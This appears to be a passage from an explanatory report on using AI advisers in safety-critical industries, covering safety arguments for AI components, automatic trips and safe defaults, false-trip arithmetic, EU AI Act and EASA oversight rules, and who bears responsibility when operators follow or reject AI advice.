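A forecaster can also help by preventing the initiating event. If its warnings let staff repair the nitrogen supply in time to prevent half of the failures, the 0.2 in the calculation falls to 0.1 and the accident frequency halves. The trip and the alarm still provide the same protection when the forecaster misses a failure. This seems a better use of machine learning than asking an operator to rely on it in the last few minutes.

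### Three arguments for accepting an AI component

British safety law generally requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Adelard identifies three claims that could help justify an AI component under that standard: the plant can tolerate the AI's failure, something else prevents the harm, or the AI reduces a larger risk than it creates. A real system will probably need different claims for different hazards.

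If a mechanical stop keeps the nitrogen valve between 30% and 70% open, and every opening in that range is safe whatever the pump is doing, the plant can tolerate bad advice from the model that recommends how far to open the valve. Adelard points out that advice from a random number generator would also be safe under these conditions, so using the model also requires evidence that it is better than a conventional alternative. Software with no connection to the controls can still cause harm, because an operator can act on a wrong diagnosis.

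Claiming that something other than the operator's judgement prevents the harm requires a monitor and a safe state for the process to move to. Adelard describes monitors that check whether the inputs are within the range the AI can handle, whether its internal state suggests uncertainty, and whether its outputs stay within safe limits. It advises against relying heavily on software that detects unfamiliar inputs, and against treating a model's confidence value as a probability. Limits on the output are easier to justify, but tight limits remove some of the benefit of using AI.

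The "something else" can also be the operator, but then the plant has to show that the operator can recognise bad advice in the time available. Most of the accidents and experiments described earlier give reason to doubt this.

Judging whether an AI adviser improves safety also requires comparing its risks with those of the alternatives. Suppose the adviser would prevent six dangerous upsets in a decade and cause one, a net gain of five. If better alarm priorities would prevent five and cause none, the adviser has no safety advantage over them. Adelard adds that an AI system that detects faults earlier may lose its benefit if it also causes more false shutdowns.

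A low upset rate is hard to establish. If a system runs for *T* years without causing an upset, the 95% upper confidence limit on its upset rate is about 3/*T* per year. Showing that it causes fewer than one upset in ten years would therefore take about 30 years without an upset. The same evidence could come from thirty similar plants in one year, if none of them changed the model during that time.

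### Handing control to someone with half the picture

Designers often rely on the operator to take over when software reaches its limits. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (Institution of Engineering and Technology, 2024) credits people with a relatively good record of responding to danger, but it also attributes many accidents to people who could not adapt quickly enough to unexpected conditions. Both can be true, since people tend to do well once they understand a situation, and a sudden handover gives them little time to understand it.

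AI can make the handover harder. A more autonomous system may have fewer displays, because its designers expect people to look at it less. It may also be hard to predict when the system is nearing a dangerous state, or to explain the situation to the operator even if the right alarm sounds.

The IET wants warnings that an operator can understand with minimal knowledge of how the AI processes data. For example, "nitrogen flow has stopped" meets that standard better than "model input outside training range". The IET also wants defined limits for handing over control and, for every foreseen failure, a human response that can make the system safe in time.

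A designer can apply this by listing each foreseen failure with its warning, the action needed and the time each takes. Any failure that leaves too little time for both would need automatic protection. The list can't include failures that nobody has thought of, so the plant also needs a safe response that does not depend on knowing what went wrong. The IET says that operators who rarely run the system themselves need practice in abnormal conditions unless the system can reach a safe state automatically.

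### Automatic protection and safe defaults

The pump trip on the methanol tank is such a response. Suppose the pressure is still falling by 1 millibar a minute, the alarm sounds at 20 millibars, as before, and a separate trip stops the pump at 13. Once no methanol is leaving, the pressure stops falling. The trip would work the same way whether a valve had jammed, a supplier had run out or a technician had closed the wrong line.

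The operator now has seven minutes between the alarm and the trip. Following good advice from an AI adviser in that time keeps the plant running. If the advice is bad, or the operator freezes, the plant trips and loses some production. The operator's judgement still affects how much methanol the plant delivers, but safety no longer depends on it unless the trip also fails.

The trip should have its own pressure gauge and its own simple logic, so that one fault cannot disable both the trip and the AI.

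With a safe default, the designer decides in advance what the system will do if nobody answers or a signal disappears, and chooses the least harmful option. On the Cambrian line, for example, the signalling computer could have held trains to a low speed after a restart until it confirmed that the speed restrictions had loaded.

### False trips

Automatic protection also has drawbacks. A false trip loses production and causes an extra shutdown and restart, when conditions are unusual and mistakes are more likely. Staff who have seen many false trips may be tempted to disable the system.

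Designers can reduce false trips by using several sensors. Suppose each sensor causes a false trip once in ten years and fails to detect a real problem one time in 100. Suppose also that these failures are independent and that technicians repair a faulty sensor within a day.

| Arrangement | Fails when needed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | Once in 10 years |
| Two sensors, either of which can trip | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 5 years |
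| Three sensors, of which two must agree | About 3 in 10,000 | Once in about 6,000 years |

The last arrangement is far better than a single sensor on both counts. A false trip happens only if a second sensor goes wrong during the day it takes to repair the first. The real figures would be much worse than calculated if one cause, such as a blocked pipe that the sensors share, could affect all three.

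### When there is no safe state

Unlike a pump, an aircraft in flight cannot stop. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes in a worked example that air traffic controllers must solve problems while the traffic keeps moving, because aircraft "cannot be parked or paused". Instead of stopping traffic, many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup system that does just enough for every aircraft to land safely as soon as possible.

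The default in such cases is a reduced service, which someone has to keep ready. A backup that controllers have not used for two years may be safe as designed, but they may have forgotten how it works. Power grids also have no harmless off state. If operators in Ohio had cut off customers in 2003 to prevent the wider blackout, some medical equipment or traffic lights would have lost power.

When stopping and waiting are both dangerous, a rule agreed in advance can replace the operator's judgement. In aviation, for example, collision-avoidance instructions now take priority over the air traffic controller's. Such a rule suits a narrow task with a few possible actions. Writing one for a refinery with several interacting faults would be much harder.

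### When the automation is wrong

Automatic protection covers only the dangers its designers prepared for, as the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal showed. Protection can also act when it shouldn't, and the operator may then be unable to stop it.

ONR's rule against switching off a working safety system accepts that some automatic shutdowns will be false. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 shutdowns are false. If operators could cancel shutdowns, they might stop 12 of the false ones but also 10 of the 980 that the plant needed. If a missed shutdown does 100 times as much harm as a false one, letting operators cancel shutdowns would prevent 12 units of harm but cause 1,000, so locking the operators out is clearly better.

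This reasoning depends on a false shutdown being fairly harmless. If the icing aid described earlier, which was wrong three times in ten, moved the controls itself, a pilot near the ground would have only seconds to notice and reverse a mistake. Locking the pilot out would be worse. Until the diagnosis is much more reliable, neither the aid nor the pilot is a good last line of defence, and leaving icing conditions earlier is better protection.

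Automatic action is suitable when it is simple and reliable and a mistaken action would do little harm. Otherwise, the designer may have to change the process itself, for example by fitting a larger nitrogen reserve so that the pressure falls more slowly.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act instead puts a person in charge of the AI. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that supply information or recommendations.

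Making operators aware of automation bias may not help much, since explaining it to Skitka's students prevented only some of their errors. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a decision. A lawyer could argue that oversight is not effective if the operator never has time to check, but a regulator or court would have to decide how much time is enough. ONR's 30-minute figure is easier to apply but covers a much narrower set of cases.

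These requirements do not apply to critical infrastructure until 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the date for the Act's listed high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026. The law firm adds that not every AI system in the listed sectors counts as high-risk. For AI built into products already covered by their own European safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

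EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, sorts AI by the role it leaves to people. Level 0 AI gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with the user or affecting decisions. Level 1 AI assists a person who decides. Level 2 AI can decide and act under human oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

Most advisory systems would fall under Level 1. The levels describe who formally decides, but time pressure can reduce that person's actual control. A pilot with ten seconds to accept a Level 1 recommendation may have less control than one who supervises a slow Level 2 system and has half an hour to reverse its actions.

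EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act's high-risk requirements, aiming to maintain aviation's current level of safety. This first proposal allows controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

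### What a real power to override involves

An operator needs more than a "reject" button to have control. Gaube and colleagues divide the ability to intervene into two parts. The overseer must be able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness and an understanding of the situation. An effective action with acceptable drawbacks must also be available at that moment.

In one air traffic example, AI predicts aircraft paths and recommends ways to avoid conflicts. The controller can accept a recommendation, change it, ignore it, or ask a pilot or colleague to verify it. Controllers and their supervisors can also turn off a faulty function and return to manual procedures without waiting for permission. If a controller has too much to do, the supervisor can split the airspace among more people.

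The controller also has evidence from outside the AI, such as the strips that record each flight and alerts from ground staff, and can use it to notice that a predicted path is wrong. But Gaube and colleagues expect oversight to fail sometimes, because of high workload or because the controller and supervisor each think the other is responsible.

This is a worked example by researchers rather than a study of a control centre, but it shows how much was missing in Zurich in 2002. The controller had full authority to turn either aircraft but had no working visual alert and no colleague to share the work.

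It is easy to overlook whether operators are willing to override the system. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. If a refinery praises operators for high output and questions every precautionary shutdown, they will learn that overriding the system is personally risky, regardless of the manual's instructions.

Under the framework, engineers and experienced controllers who are not short of time can also review logs of accepted and rejected recommendations, look for repeated errors and correct the system. These reviews come too late to help an operator who has two minutes to decide, but they may improve the advice that later operators get.

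### Who answers for a followed or rejected recommendation?

Adelard assumes that operators are ultimately responsible for the conclusions they draw from an AI's logs and diagnoses. It says that operators need to be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools, to take ownership of the AI's output.

There are good reasons to hold operators accountable. In an emergency, a plant needs someone who can act without waiting for a group decision, and that person often has information that the software lacks. Operators who expect to explain their decisions may examine the evidence more carefully. If no one in the control room is accountable for a decision, everyone there can assume that the software's supplier has anticipated every problem.

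M. C. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this arrangement can also protect the wrong party, the technology and its makers, because the human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Gaube and colleagues cite this work when they warn that overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers or organisations.

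Blame may also change what operators do. Suppose an operator expects a penalty of 10 for rejecting advice that turns out to be right, because the log will record that they ignored a warning, and a penalty of 2 for following advice that turns out to be wrong. If *w* is the probability that the advice is wrong, rejecting it has the lower expected penalty only when 2*w* > 10(1 − *w*), which means *w* is above about 83%. If both mistakes do equal harm to the plant, rejecting the advice is better for the plant whenever *w* is above 50%. When *w* is between 50% and about 83%, an operator who knows that the advice is probably wrong still has a personal reason to follow it.

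The two positions conflict less if people are held responsible for what they could control. A fair investigator could ask whether the operator had the time, evidence, skill and authority to reach a different decision. If the operator had all four and did not use them, some accountability seems reasonable. If there was too little time for the check, the people who determined how much time was available are more responsible. These may be the designers who set the alarm limit, or the managers who put one person in charge of two consoles.

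By this test, the Cambrian signallers bear little blame, since they had no evidence that anything was wrong. Enbridge's staff are harder to judge. They had plenty of time and a rule requiring them to stop, but their training had gaps and a draft procedure weakened the rule. Both they and the managers had some control, and it would be wrong to excuse either group entirely.

The IET recommends setting out these responsibilities before anything goes wrong. Someone should be responsible for making sure the system is used only in conditions where it is known to work, and the operator should know which situations to watch for. If a plant has changed its pump and nobody has retested the valve model, the person responsible for the system's use should withdraw the model before an operator has to judge its advice.

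Investigators can apply the test only if the plant records when each recommendation appeared, what other alarms were active, and how long the operator had to respond. A log that shows only that an operator rejected a recommendation at 3:14 a.m. makes the operator look careless, even if the recommendation appeared at 3:13 among 40 alarms, with a deadline of 3:15, and so left about two minutes to check it.
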